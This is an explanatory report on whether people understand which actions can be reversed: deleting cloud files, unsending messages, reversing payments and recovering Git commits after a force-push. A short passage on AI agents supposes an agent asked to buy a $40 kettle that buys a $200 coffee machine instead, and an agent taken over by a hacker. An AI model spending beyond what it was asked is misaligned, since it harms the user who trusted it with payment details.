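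Some interviewees avoided deleting files from shared folders because they weren't sure whether other people would lose the files too. Some of those who deleted files for privacy thought deletion was permanent, so they could leave files in the "deleted items" folder without knowing it. This was bad for their privacy, although it would have let them recover the files if they changed their minds.

In the 2022 study, Ramokapane and colleagues asked 20 cloud users, in four groups of five, how they would want to delete various kinds of data, from passport copies to meme videos. The groups could choose complete and instant deletion, deletion with recovery for a limited time, deletion with recovery at any time, deletion that left parts of the data recoverable, or no deletion at all. They chose first for a personal account and then for a folder shared with family.

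One might expect people to want sensitive files erased and everything else recoverable, but their preferences were less tidy. Three of the four groups wanted to delete a large, random wildlife video completely, because they saw no reason to keep it. One group argued that medical reports, though sensitive, might need to be recoverable because a person can't always reproduce a record of a past condition. Genetic information, by contrast, could be obtained again. Some participants also wanted complete deletion if files in the trash used up their storage allowance. One hadn't known that they could, and wondered whether this was why she "used to buy storage all the time". (On ownCloud, deleted files don't count towards the allowance.)

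For the shared folder, the groups moved towards recoverable deletion or not deleting at all. One participant said that her brother would permanently delete his old pictures if he could, so with family she would want recovery "every time". Participants were also more cautious when many people shared a folder, because it would be harder to get everyone's permission. One explained that recoverable deletion would let you hide a file from everyone and bring it back if they noticed.

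They were happier to delete their own contributions completely. One student changed groups after the other members complained to a lecturer that he had done nothing. He then deleted everything in their shared folder and said he would want such a deletion to be permanent, though his former group would presumably have wanted to be able to recover the files.

These preferences may depend partly on how the researchers asked. In a pilot session without the list of deletion types, participants considered only whether or not to delete. They expressed more varied preferences once the researchers described the alternatives. Outside a study, many people may never think about which kind of deletion they want, especially as cloud services seldom offer a choice.

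Khan, Tran and colleagues had 108 long-term users of Google Drive or Dropbox label their own files. According to Ramokapane and colleagues, the study found that people want to be able to recover work and school files they delete by mistake. This doesn't show whether people believe recovery is available, since they could want it because they know about the trash and rely on it, or because they fear that there isn't one.

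One group in the 2022 study debated whether providers published any information about recovering files deleted from the trash, and mostly agreed that they did not. Google's help page for Drive does address this, but it contradicts itself, as described earlier. Three of the four groups considered information about such recovery critical, and the fourth considered it important.

Ramokapane has since developed "explainable deletion", which News Arena India describes as a way of telling users about a deletion in small pieces under the headings what, how, when, who, where and why. Users could learn from such a notice who will lose the file and how long they have to get it back, the two questions that came up in the studies of shared folders.

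### Does fear of permanent loss stop people from deleting?

The survey results in *Deletion Considered Harmful* might suggest that people are reluctant to delete files. The researchers asked 51 people, mostly knowledge workers, how they managed files and other material on their computers. On a scale from 0 (keeping everything) to 1 (always deleting things that no longer had potential value), the median score was 0.25. The median for filing things in named categories was 0.875. Even very organised people avoided deletion. The most common strategy had a deletion score of 0.09 and scores of at least 0.96 on every other measure.

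People who deleted more were also slightly less likely to say they could easily find things. The correlation was −0.215 for material they were currently using and −0.141 for material from old projects. The paper concludes that deletion is counterproductive, but people who already struggled to find things might have deleted more to reduce the clutter. The paper also reports a p-value of 0.013 for the weaker correlation, but with 51 independent answers it would be about 0.32, which is far from significant. The analysis must therefore have counted several answers from each person, presumably one for each type of material. Answers from the same person are likely to be similar, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence.

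The paper attributes people's reluctance to delete partly to "the irreversible nature of deletion", but the researchers did not ask whether participants believed deletion was irreversible. Deletion on an ordinary laptop can usually be undone at first. The researchers recommend that designers offer "reversible soft deletion", which most participants probably already had in the form of a trash folder.

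Perhaps the participants forgot about the trash, or didn't trust it. The low scores could also reflect how hard it is to judge what will be useful later. When Murillo and colleagues asked their interviewees to mark on a timeline when various kinds of data would stop being useful, all of them struggled. Data that seemed useless could become useful again, as when someone returned to an online shop that had their old address. Files can become useful again too, and someone who might want to reuse a contract in two years gets little reassurance from a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days.

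## Do people know whether a sent message can be taken back?

Taking back a message means stopping it before it arrives or removing it from someone else's device. Email and messaging programs label the buttons for this "undo", "unsend", "recall" or "delete", but users can't reliably tell from the label which of four things will happen.

| What the program does | Example | What happens to the recipient's copy |
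|---|---|---|
| Waits a few seconds before sending | Undo Send in Gmail | It never arrives, if the sender cancels in time |
| Asks the recipient's mail system to remove the email | Message recall in Outlook | It disappears if the request succeeds |
| Deletes the message from the sender's chat only | "Delete for me" in WhatsApp | It stays |
| Deletes the message from everyone's chat | "Delete for everyone" in WhatsApp | It disappears from the chat, but other copies may survive |

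Gmail can fully undo a send because the email hasn't left yet. After the user clicks Send, Gmail holds the email for five seconds by default. According to the consumer group Which?, users can extend this to 30 seconds, but only on a computer. Clicking Undo in that time turns the email back into a draft, and the recipient never learns of it.

Outlook's recall tries to remove an email that has already arrived. It works only if both people have Microsoft 365 or Exchange accounts in the same organisation, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. It therefore can't help someone who has sent a price list to the wrong client. KnowBe4's *How To Recall An Email In Outlook*, which describes older versions of Outlook, adds that recall fails if the recipient has read the email or a rule has moved it out of the inbox. If a rule has moved it, the recipient gets the original and a notice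 about the recall, which probably makes them more likely to read the original.

Messaging apps can do more than email to take back a sent message because one company usually controls the app at both ends, whereas different organisations may run the sender's and the recipient's email systems. But when WhatsApp introduced "Delete for everyone" in October 2017, it warned that recipients might see a message before it disappeared or if the deletion failed (MacRumors, 2017). WhatsApp would not tell the sender if the deletion failed, according to The Independent's *WhatsApp Delete for Everyone will not always actually unsend your messages*.

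### What is left after "delete for everyone"?

Suppose Alice pastes a password into a group chat by mistake. Bob replies to ask what it is, and the app quotes her message above his reply. Alice then notices her mistake and deletes her message for everyone.

| Step | Alice's message | The quotation in Bob's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends the password | Visible | None yet |
| Bob replies | Visible | Visible |
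| Alice deletes her message for everyone | Gone | Still visible in Signal and WhatsApp, but gone in Messenger's encrypted "secret conversations" |

The last row comes from tests by the digital rights group EFF, described in a post last updated in October 2023. Signal kept about 70 characters of the deleted message in the quotation, and WhatsApp kept about 115. Those limits would truncate a long message but leave nearly any password fully readable. The Next Web (2018) reported the same behavior in WhatsApp a few months after the deletion feature came out.

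Alice would have been safer if she had deleted the message before Bob replied, but he could still have read it, taken a screenshot or saved it in a backup of the chat. According to The Next Web's *WhatsApp’s ‘Delete for Everyone’ doesn’t delete media files from iPhones* (2019), deleted photos also stayed on the iPhones of group members who had set WhatsApp to save pictures to the camera roll. Alice's best course is to change the password, a form of compensation that works even if Bob has kept a copy of the message.

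The messaging company may also keep a copy for a while. Messenger Bot's *Does Messenger Delete Messages on Both Sides* (2026), a guide based on Meta's help pages, says that Meta can review a deleted message if someone reports it within 14 days, or within six hours in an encrypted chat.

### What did people think they had deleted?

Schnitzler, Utz and colleagues tested whether people who had just deleted a message knew what the deletion did (*User Perception and Expectations on Deleting Instant Messages*, 2018). An extended article, *Exploring user perceptions of deletion in mobile instant messaging applications* (2020), gives more detailed results and compares 17 apps as they worked in January 2019.

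Ten of the 17 apps could delete a message from the recipient's device. Instagram, Skype and Snapchat always did so, while WhatsApp and six others let the sender choose. The remaining seven apps, including Facebook Messenger, could not delete the recipient's copy. "Delete" usually removed only the sender's copy, but in Skype it removed everyone's. Some apps had a time limit, from two minutes in WeChat to 24 hours in Line.

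The experiment took place in February 2018 in a university cafeteria in Bochum, Germany. The researchers analysed answers from 125 people, whose median age was 25. They gave each person a phone with WhatsApp, Skype or Facebook Messenger open, choosing the app at random. The participant sent a message, saw it arrive on a second phone, and deleted it from the first. The researchers asked where the message had been deleted, then showed the participant the second phone and asked whether the result matched their expectations.

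| | WhatsApp | Skype | Facebook Messenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where "delete" removed the message | Sender's phone or both, as chosen | Both phones | Sender's phone only |
| Correct predictions, as published | 34 of 39 (87%) | 9 of 38 (24%) | 38 of 45 (84%) |
| "Yes, the result matched my expectations" | 31 of 39 (80%) | 20 of 41 (49%) | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| Already used this app | 34 of 39 (87%) | 12 of 41 (29%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |

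In their summary, Schnitzler and colleagues report that 80% of the WhatsApp group could correctly assess the effects of deletion, compared with 49% of the Skype group. These figures come from the question people answered after seeing the result, so they are not a very good measure of what people knew beforehand. Some people answered "no" because the "message deleted" notice surprised them, even though their prediction about the two phones was right. In the Skype group, at least eight people answered "yes" after making a wrong prediction, perhaps because the result seemed obvious in hindsight.

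In the Skype group, 26 people predicted that the message would disappear only from the sender's phone, and three predicted that it would disappear only from the recipient's. In the Facebook group, all seven people who were wrong predicted that it would disappear from both phones.

Most of the Skype group therefore underestimated how reversible sending a message was. Someone with this belief might not bother to delete a message they regretted, even if the recipient hadn't read it yet. The seven Facebook users made the more dangerous mistake of overestimating reversibility, because they could have gone on thinking that an embarrassing message was gone while the recipient still had it.

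The published figure for correct predictions about WhatsApp is too high. The 2020 article counts both "sender's phone only" (eight answers) and "both phones" (26 answers) as correct, because WhatsApp offers both options. But only three people had chosen "Delete for me", so at least five of the eight were wrong about what they had just done. At most 29 of the 39 predictions (74%) were correct, which is still far better than Skype's 24%.

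### Did the wording make the difference?

Schnitzler and colleagues think that people understood WhatsApp better because its interface made the effect of deleting a message clearer. Users had to choose between "Delete for me" and "Delete for everyone", which largely shows them that a message can be deleted for other people too, whereas Skype had a single "Delete" command with no explanation. The two apps differed significantly on the question about expectations (p = 0.026 after correcting for multiple comparisons). Facebook Messenger did not differ significantly from either.

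But the WhatsApp group also knew their app much better. Most of them already used it, while fewer than a third of the Skype group used Skype. Comparing existing users with newcomers to the same app would help show whether familiarity mattered, but the published results don't allow this, and only five people in the WhatsApp group were newcomers anyway.

Familiarity can't fully explain the results, since fewer than half of the Facebook group used Messenger, yet 84% of the group predicted correctly. Regular WhatsApp users also didn't necessarily know about "Delete for everyone". The feature was only four months old, and 57% of all participants said they almost never deleted messages.

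Another explanation is that people assume "delete" affects only their own copy. Most people in both the Skype and Facebook groups gave this answer, which happened to be right for Messenger but wrong for Skype. If they were relying on that assumption, the Facebook group may not have understood its app any better than the Skype group did. Experience with WhatsApp, which 39 of the 41 people in the Skype group used, could even have misled them. When they saw no "for everyone" option in Skype, they may have concluded that Skype couldn't delete the recipient's copy. One participant had thought that deleting a message from the other person's phone "only worked in WhatsApp".

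It is also unclear what the Facebook group saw on the screen. According to the 2018 paper, Messenger did not explain what deleting would do, but the 2020 article describes a confirmation box telling users that they could delete only their own copy. If the tested version had this box, the Facebook result would be good evidence for the authors' view that explanations help.

Clear labels probably help, but someone would need to test the same app with and without them to find out how much. Labels evidently don't work for everyone, as at least five people chose "Delete for everyone" and then said the message had been deleted only from their own phone.

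Of the 41 people in the Skype group, only nine thought that Skype had deleted both copies, but 35 wanted messages to disappear from both phones or wanted to choose each time. Across all three groups, 63% did not want the recipient to see a deletion notice, and 69% opposed any limit on deleting messages. Those who wanted a limit mostly suggested allowing deletion only for unread messages or only within a certain time, most often an hour. A few people opposed letting users delete sent messages at all, and one said that it creates "an illusion of deletability" because people can take screenshots.

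### How the apps work now

All three apps have changed since the experiment. WhatsApp still offers the same choice, but senders now have two days to delete a message for everyone. The limit was originally seven minutes. In March 2018, WhatsApp announced an increase to 68 minutes and 16 seconds. The two-day limit came in 2022, as MSPoweruser reported. According to Which?, senders can also edit a message within 15 minutes of sending it.

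A WhatsApp sender who taps "Delete for me" by mistake loses their own copy of the message while the recipient keeps theirs, and presumably can no longer select the message to delete it for everyone. ContentStudio (2026) describes a five-second undo for this mistake. A sender who misses it may therefore be unable to withdraw the message, even if the two days allowed for doing so have not passed.

Facebook's *New Messenger Feature Gives You Ability to Remove Messages for Everyone* (2019) introduced a way to delete a message for everyone in a chat within ten minutes of sending it. By 2022 there was no time limit, according to MSPoweruser. The options are now called "Delete for you" and "Delete for everyone", although Messenger Bot notes that some parts of the app may still show older labels. Deleting a whole conversation still removes only the user's own copy.

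A Messenger user who learned in 2018 that deleting a message removed only their own copy was right at the time, but would now underestimate what they can take back. Signal users could make the same mistake, because Signal had no way to delete a message from other people's phones in January 2019 and now allows it for 24 hours after sending. The study's most striking result was about Skype, which Microsoft closed in May 2025.

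### Do people know how long they have to unsend an email?

Researchers do not seem to have tested this. The closest evidence comes from ZeroBounce, a company that checks email addresses, which counted online searches in the UK. According to BetaNews' *The searches that reveal the most common email mistakes* (2025), people searched for "how to unsend email" 4,075 times a month, and for "sent email to wrong person" nearly 100 times.

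These numbers show that people want to take emails back, but not whether they think they can. Some may know that their program has the feature and be looking for the button, while others may not know whether it's possible. Most Gmail users who start searching only after sending the email will be too late, because they have only five seconds to cancel it.

Help pages can add to the confusion by using the same word for different mechanisms. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* is about Gmail's delayed send and explains that users cannot recall an email after the delay. Someone who has used Outlook at work could reasonably take "recall" to mean retrieving an email from the recipient's inbox.

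Any test of whether people know a sent message can be taken back would have to specify the program, the recipient and the time since sending. A Gmail user has only seconds to undo a send, while an Outlook user may still be able to recall an email to a colleague an hour later.

### What do people think others can still see?

People who delete social media posts often assume that someone may notice. *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy Experiences, Expectations, and Measures* (Minaei, Mondal and Kate, 2020) surveyed 191 people in Europe and the United States, 82% of whom had deleted at least one post. Fifty-four participants knew that others had noticed their deletions, and nine said this had caused discomfort.

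Participants worried more about companies and governments noticing their deletions than about friends, family or coworkers doing so. They thought ordinary deletion did little to protect sensitive posts from this kind of attention. Their concern is reasonable, because services such as Politwoops collect posts that people have deleted from Twitter. But the survey measured what people believed and wanted, and did not check whether anyone had kept copies of the participants' posts.

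Deleting a post can also give a false impression of what it contained. 51% of the participants thought that a deleted post was sensitive, damaging or embarrassing to its author, yet they said they deleted their own posts mainly because the posts were no longer relevant. WhatsApp's "This message was deleted" notice may arouse similar suspicions when the sender was only correcting a typo. One of the people in the cafeteria had expected the message to disappear completely, and objected that the notice "sparks mistrust".

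## Do people know which payments can be reversed?

When people say they want their money back after a payment, they may mean that they want to cancel the payment before it goes through, get a refund from the recipient, dispute the charge, or have the bank reimburse them for fraud.

| | Who decides | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a pending payment | The payer or the seller, if the payment service allows it | It never reaches the recipient |
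| Refund | The recipient | The recipient sends it back |
| Dispute | The bank or card issuer | The bank investigates, and may take the money back from the seller |
| Reimbursement after fraud | The bank, within legal rules | The bank pays the customer, even if the thief keeps the money |

Only the first stops the payment itself. The others compensate the payer, and they depend on different people agreeing to different things. Someone who has often had refunds from shops may therefore be wrong to expect one from a stranger on a payment app.

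### Who can reverse each kind of payment?

Credit cards give customers the most options for reversing a payment. The card issuer pays the seller first and bills the customer later, so the customer can contest a charge before paying for it. In the United States, customers can dispute charges they didn't make and charges for goods that never arrived.

A debit card payment comes straight out of the customer's bank account. Kathy Stokes, who directs AARP's work on fraud prevention, told The Washington Informer that debit and credit cards offer "essentially the same protections", but that a debit card customer has to manage without the money while the bank investigates.

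The comparison works best for fraud. Regulation E, the US federal rule on electronic payments to and from consumers' accounts, covers debit cards, ordinary electronic bank transfers and person-to-person apps such as Zelle and Venmo. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* list the errors that a bank must correct under this rule. They include unauthorised and incorrect transfers, but not goods that never arrived. A debit card customer whose goods never arrived has to rely on the card network's own rules, which can offer more protection than the law requires.

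Customers have 60 days to report an unauthorised payment, counted from when the bank sends the statement showing it. The bank must investigate promptly and can't require the customer to contact the seller first. If it finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. Banks may agree among themselves that a payment is final, but according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau this doesn't reduce the customer's protection. A payment can therefore be irreversible between two banks while the customer still gets the money back.

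NCOA, an American charity for older people, warns that payments through apps typically can't be cancelled once sent. The sender can ask the recipient to return the money, but the recipient may refuse.

Cryptocurrency users have no bank they can ask to reverse a payment. Many computers hold copies of a shared ledger, the blockchain, and after they accept a transaction nobody can erase it. *RTM* (2020), a proposal for a blockchain with revocable payments, describes partial exceptions. The Lightning Network, a system built on top of Bitcoin, can cancel unconfirmed transactions. A network can also adopt a "hard fork", a change to its rules that could undo past payments, but this is controversial and nobody would do it to reverse one customer's mistyped payment.

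### Fraud with and without the customer's permission

Under Regulation E, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without authority and the customer got no benefit from it. This definition covers one of two very similar scams but not the other.

| What the fraudster does | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks into the customer's account and sends a payment | Unauthorised, so Regulation E protects the customer | Separate rules on unauthorised payments apply |
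| Poses as the bank, gets the customer to read out a login code, and sends a payment | Unauthorised, so Regulation E protects the customer | Separate rules on unauthorised payments apply |
| Poses as the bank and persuades the customer to send a payment | The customer initiated it, so this protection generally doesn't apply | The bank must usually reimburse the customer |

Customers don't lose the American protection by being careless. Someone who writes their PIN on their debit card is no more liable for a thief's withdrawals than anyone else, though they may bear part of the loss if they report it late. They may therefore be better protected than a careful person who was tricked by a convincing caller into sending money.

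American banks can still choose to reimburse people who sent the money themselves, but customers can't count on it. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports cites a congressional subcommittee's finding that the three largest banks reimbursed victims of Zelle scams 38% of the time in 2023, down from 62% in 2019.

In the UK, the third kind of scam is called authorised push payment fraud. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse victims who paid through Faster Payments, the system behind most everyday bank transfers. The limit is £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator (2024) calculated that this limit would fully cover 99.8% of such scams by number and 90% by value, provided they fell within the policy.

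Banks can deduct up to £100 from a claim and can refuse claims from customers who did not meet a standard of caution. Neither rule applies to vulnerable customers, according to the law firm Allen & Overy. The policy also excludes payments made for an unlawful purpose and claims already subject to a civil dispute. Someone who loses more than the limit can still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award up to £430,000, according to TLT, another law firm.

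Even people who follow the news could be wrong about these rules. The Payment Systems Regulator first announced a limit of £415,000, then cut it shortly before the policy took effect. A British customer who remembers the first figure would overestimate their protection, and one who learned years ago that banks didn't have to refund such payments would underestimate it.

### The same $200 mistake by card, app and cryptocurrency

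Suppose Maria, who lives in the United States, owes a photographer $200 and accidentally pays another photographer with a similar name. Nobody deceived her and nobody else used her account, so the rules on fraud don't help her.

| | Credit card | Payment app | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the payment be cancelled? | Perhaps by the photographer who received it, while the charge is pending | Typically not | Not once it is on the blockchain |
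| Can the recipient return the money? | Yes, as a refund | Yes, as a new payment | Yes, as a new payment |
| Can anyone overrule a recipient who refuses? | Perhaps the card issuer | Usually not | No |

Maria has the best chance of recovering the credit card payment, because she can argue to the issuer that she paid for a service and received nothing. She might not succeed, since she made the payment herself.

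With the app, she could try to argue that this was an "incorrect" transfer, one of the errors covered by Regulation E. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau doesn't explain in its answers whether an incorrect transfer includes a customer's own mistake. In practice, payment apps generally do not take responsibility for money sent to the wrong person, according to Consumer Reports (2023).

With cryptocurrency, she depends entirely on the recipient to return the money. In this example she at least knows whom to ask. If she had mistyped the address, a long string of characters, she might be unable to find out who controlled it, or whether anybody did.

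### Do people think they can reclaim money sent through an app?

The most direct evidence is a November 2019 survey of 2,842 American adults, which the research organisation NORC ran for AARP. It included a quiz question about whether people can reclaim money they send by mistake through a payment app, and 52% got it wrong. AARP (2020) concluded that about half of people believe they can get the money back.

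The survey may show less than that. AARP's *Older Americans Slower to Adopt Payment Apps* describes the same 52% as "not aware" that mistaken or fraudulent payments typically can't be reclaimed. That group could include people who simply didn't know, and they might be as cautious as those who answered correctly. Neither account gives the exact wording of the question.

AARP's announcement also presents the result as a finding about people who use payment apps, but the 52% is a share of all adults, and 29% of them didn't use the apps. The published results don't show how many users got the question wrong. It could be anywhere from about a third of them, if every non-user got it wrong, to nearly three-quarters, if every non-user got it right.

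People who thought they could reclaim the money weren't necessarily unreasonable. In March 2022, Consumer Reports surveyed 2,116 American adults, and 6% of those who had ever used a payment app said they had sent money to the wrong person. Consumer Reports also asked people who had tried to resolve any kind of problem about their latest attempt. The provider had resolved the problem for 26%, 22% had got their money back from the recipient, and 21% had been unable to resolve it.

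Only about 300 people answered this last question, and many of them had problems other than a mistaken payment. Still, their answers don't fit well with the same report's statement that money sent through an app is "unrecoverable". Some people who failed AARP's quiz may have been thinking of asking for the money back, which sometimes works.

### Do people know that cards and apps offer different protection?

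AARP's *How Much Do You Know About Holiday-Related Scams in 2025?* (2025) reports how 1,849 American adults answered ten true-or-false statements, including one about legal protection. It stated that payment apps protect customers just as much as a credit card does, and only 35% correctly answered that this was false.

That is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, but it doesn't necessarily mean that most people believe the opposite, because the remaining 65% probably includes people who weren't sure. AARP's *Holiday Shopping and Scams Survey* (2024), a similar quiz from the year before, explicitly included them in its published figure for wrong answers.

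People may also tend to answer "true" when in doubt. In the 2025 quiz, an average of 62% of respondents got the four true statements right, but only 41% got the six false ones right. The false statements may have been harder, though. To find out, AARP could give half the respondents the opposite statement, that credit cards offer more protection than payment apps.

One statement did come close to this. When AARP asked whether a credit card is the safest way to pay online, 55% correctly answered "true", compared with 56% in the 2024 survey (AARP, 2024) and 64% in another AARP survey reported by The Washington Informer. Depending on the statement, about a third or more than half of Americans seem to know that credit cards are safer. Some may know this without knowing why, or without realising how little an app will do about a mistaken payment.

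Both of AARP's questions about apps count people as wrong only for being too optimistic, so they miss people who are too pessimistic. Suppose a hacker empties someone's account through a payment app, and the victim assumes the money is gone because "app payments are final". This person would do well on the quiz but might never make a claim under Regulation E. In the Consumer Reports survey, 9% of people who had a problem with an app did nothing to resolve it. Some may have thought it was hopeless, and others may have lost too little to care.

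### Confidence, caution and losses

Other surveys cover related topics but not whether people know which payments can be reversed. In October 2022, Consumer Reports asked 2,084 American adults how well they understood payment apps. Among users, 51% agreed that they were fully informed about the potential risks, compared with 26% of non-users. The survey didn't test whether those who agreed were right.

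A month earlier, Consumer Reports had asked a different sample how often they checked that they were paying the right person. Among app users, 66% said they always checked when paying someone for the first time, but only 39% when paying someone again. Those who checked less often on repeat payments might have thought that a mistake would be easy to fix, or just that they were unlikely to make one with a familiar contact.

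Surveys of losses are even less informative about beliefs. For Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), NORC surveyed 4,682 American adults and found that 17% had lost money to a cyberattack or digital scam. This includes people who later got their money back, so the figure doesn't show how many payments were reversed, let alone how many people had expected them to be. Big Island Now's *84% of respondents of AARP survey say they were targeted by scammers* (2026) reports that 84% of the 1,801 adults in AARP's 2026 holiday survey had been the target or victim of a common scam. Being targeted, for example by a fake delivery text, doesn't show whether someone's beliefs about refunds are accurate.

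### Do cryptocurrency users know that payments are final?

Some people clearly know when a payment can't be reversed. *Of Two Minds, Multiple Addresses, and One History* (2015) describes interviews in which users and non-users of Bitcoin named the lack of any way to reverse payments as a disadvantage. Most of the users had misconceptions about how Bitcoin worked, so people apparently don't need to understand the technology to know that a payment is final. The users also wanted the government to insure their deposits, which suggests that they would have liked some way to recover lost money.

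Later evidence points the other way. For *The U in Crypto Stands for Usable* (2021), Voskobojnikov, Wiese and colleagues collected 45,821 reviews of the five leading mobile cryptocurrency wallets, the apps people use to hold and send cryptocurrency. They analysed 6,859 reviews about user experience and concluded that both new and experienced users struggled in ways that could lead to irreversible losses. According to a summary of the study in *Centralized Trust in Decentralized Systems* (2025), users often mistakenly believed that transactions were reversible.

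"Often" is hard to interpret here. People are more likely to review an app after something has gone wrong, and those who know that a payment is final have less reason to complain to the app's makers. A reviewer who demands a refund may also know that the transaction is permanent and hope the company will pay anyway. The reviews show that some people have this misconception, but not how common it is among all users.

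The two studies may also have reached different kinds of people. Bitcoin was less familiar in 2015, and people who used it then were probably more interested in how it differed from a bank. A wallet downloaded today may look much like a banking app, with a balance and a "send" button.

Storing cryptocurrency with a company could strengthen the impression that payments can be reversed. Krombholz, Judmayer and colleagues surveyed 990 Bitcoin users for *The Other Side of the Coin* and found that about 46% kept at least some of their bitcoins with a web-hosted service. Such a service may have a support desk and a way to reset passwords, but its staff can't reverse a payment already on the blockchain.

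*User Mental Models of Cryptocurrency Systems* (Mai, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2020) examined 29 people's ideas about cryptocurrency in more depth. The participants did drawing and card-assignment tasks, according to *From Social Engineering to Quantum Threats* (2023). The main misconceptions Mai and colleagues report are about anonymity and private keys, the secret codes that let people spend their cryptocurrency. They found that users often failed to manage their keys securely, and that the available wallets and exchanges did not make up for these misunderstandings.

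People can also overestimate reversibility because they misunderstand private keys. A bank customer who forgets a password can prove who they are and get a new one, but someone who loses the only copy of a private key permanently loses access to their money, even though it's still visible on the blockchain. A person could know that payments are final and still not realise that losing the key is irreversible too.

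### What if an AI agent makes the payment?

It is not settled how payment rules apply to purchases by AI agents. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's answers on Regulation E don't mention AI agents, but they address customers who let another person use their account. If a customer gives someone their debit card, that person's payments don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to use it. For example, if a man lends his card to his brother for groceries and the brother buys a television, the man can't use Regulation E's protection against unauthorised payments.

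Suppose the man instead gives his card details to an agent and asks it to buy a $40 kettle, and it buys a $200 coffee machine. The bank could compare the agent to the brother and treat the purchase as authorised. The man could reply that software isn't a "person" to whom he gave his card, and that he never authorised this purchase. The case would be different if a hacker had taken control of the agent, since the Bureau treats a payment as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the customer's details through fraud. The man may be able to return the coffee machine whatever the bank decides.

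*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that when an agent pays in cryptocurrency, any harm it causes may be difficult or impossible to undo. A conventional payment sent to the wrong recipient can often be reversed, but a payment recorded on a blockchain is permanent. Mistakes involving smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that can move money automatically, are also permanent in most cases, because the code usually can't be changed or deleted afterwards.

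## Do developers know what can be recovered after a force-push?

Software developers use Git to keep earlier versions of their code and combine their work with other people's. One of its most feared commands is the force-push, which makes a shared branch point to a different history and can remove a colleague's work from that branch. The removed work usually survives for a while, but some Git commands with milder names destroy work that Git can't recover.

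### Commits, branches and copies

A developer saves work in Git by making a commit, a snapshot of the project's files that records who made it, when, and which commit came before it. Nobody can change a commit once it exists, as Evans (2025) explains in a draft page on how Git stores data. Even "amending" a commit creates a new one, and Git eventually deletes the old one.

A Git branch is a name that points to the branch's latest commit. Git finds the earlier commits by following each commit back to the one before it. If *main* points to commit B, and B came after A, the history of *main* is A → B. When a developer makes commit C on *main*, Git moves *main* to C. Moving *main* back to B removes C from the branch's history but doesn't delete C.

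Developers normally each have a complete copy of the project and its history, and they share work through another copy on a server, called the remote. Pushing sends a developer's new commits to the remote and updates the branch there. Fetching downloads other people's commits without changing the developer's own branches. Each developer's copy also records where the remote's branches were when it last contacted the server.

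### A force-push, step by step

Suppose Priya and Tom both work on *main*, and everyone's history is A → B.

1. Priya makes commit C and pushes it. The remote's history is now A → B → C.
2. Tom, who hasn't fetched C, makes commit D. His history is A → B → D.
3. Tom tries to push. Git refuses, because moving the remote's branch from C to D would drop C.
4. Tom force-pushes. The remote's history is now A → B → D.

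| Copy | Where *main* points | Does the copy still contain C? |
|---|---|---|
| The remote | D | Usually, for a time, but no branch leads to it |
| Tom's | D | No, because he never fetched it |
| Priya's | C | Yes, and it is still on her branch |

If Priya notices, she can fetch D, merge it with C and push the result, which keeps both. If she force-pushed her own history instead, she would restore C but drop D.

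Tom may not realise what he is doing in step 4. In an example from the software company Atlassian, Bob has just rebased his work, which means recreating his commits on top of a different starting point. Git then rejects his push because of Alice's new commit. Since Git often rejects an ordinary push after a rebase, Bob assumes that the rebase caused the rejection and forces the push. The error message included a hint that the remote contained work he didn't have.

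*Git: Force push safely with --force-with-lease and --force-if-includes* (2023), a guide for developers, warns that a force-push removes other people's commits "without any indication". If Bob force-pushes over Alice's commit, he does get a small clue, because Git prints "forced update" with the IDs of the old and new commits. The old ID could help someone find Alice's commit again. But only Bob sees this message, and it doesn't tell him that he removed someone else's work.

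### How long can someone get C back?

Priya's copy keeps C as long as her branch points to it. If she sees that her branch no longer matches the remote and resets it to D without thinking, C will no longer be on anyone's branch.

She can still look up C's ID in the reflog, a record on her own computer of where her branches have pointed, and give the commit a new branch name. Git's clean-up process, garbage collection, won't delete C as long as the reflog has an entry for it. Git's configuration documentation gives default limits for the reflog, and an older version of its clean-up manual gives one for commits and other stored data that nothing refers to.

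| What Git keeps | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Reflog entries for commits still in the branch's history | 90 days |
| Reflog entries for commits no longer in the branch's history | 30 days |
| Stored data that no branch, reflog entry or other reference leads to | 2 weeks |

The 30-day limit applies to C because Priya's branch no longer includes it. The two weeks usually don't give her extra time, since Git counts them from when it wrote the data to disk, and C is more than two weeks old when the 30 days end. But Git doesn't delete C as soon as the 30 days end. According to Git's manual for the *gc* command, some ordinary commands check whether a clean-up is due, so C could survive much longer in a copy that nobody is using. Priya could also lose it sooner if she has changed the limits or told Git to clean up immediately.

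Reflogs stay on the computer where Git recorded them. In undated notes, the developer sitaramc points out that the reflog is the one thing people lose when they clone a project as a backup. A new colleague who clones the project after Tom's force-push therefore gets neither C nor a record that it existed.

The remote may also still contain C, but users of a hosting service such as GitHub normally can't search the server's files or decide when it cleans them up. They can look for the commit by its ID, ask the company for help, or find a colleague who has a copy. GitHub often still shows a dropped commit to anyone who opens a URL containing its ID, but it's unwise to depend on this.

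Public projects leave more traces of overwritten commits. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (Mockus, 2026) compared a public log of pushes to GitHub with World of Code, an archive that regularly copies public projects and never deletes a commit it has collected. Someone might find C's ID in the log and C itself in the archive, if the archive copied the project before Tom's force-push. Neither the log nor the archive would help with a company's private code.

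Mockus estimates that 25% of 78 million public repositories (copies of a project) had had at least one force-push. The log doesn't label force-pushes, so Mockus inferred one whenever a push didn't start where the previous one had ended. A missing log entry looks the same, so the estimate could be quite inaccurate. Mockus also says that commits removed by rewriting a project's history no longer exist "anywhere", but the study only checked the archive. Some are probably still on developers' laptops.

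Someone who force-pushes to remove a password they committed by mistake should therefore change the password too, like Alice in the group chat.

### Can Git stop Tom from dropping C?

Developers can use a more cautious force-push, `--force-with-lease`. With this option, Git moves the remote's branch only if the branch is still where Tom's copy last recorded it. In the example, Tom's copy recorded it at B but the remote is at C, so Git refuses the push.

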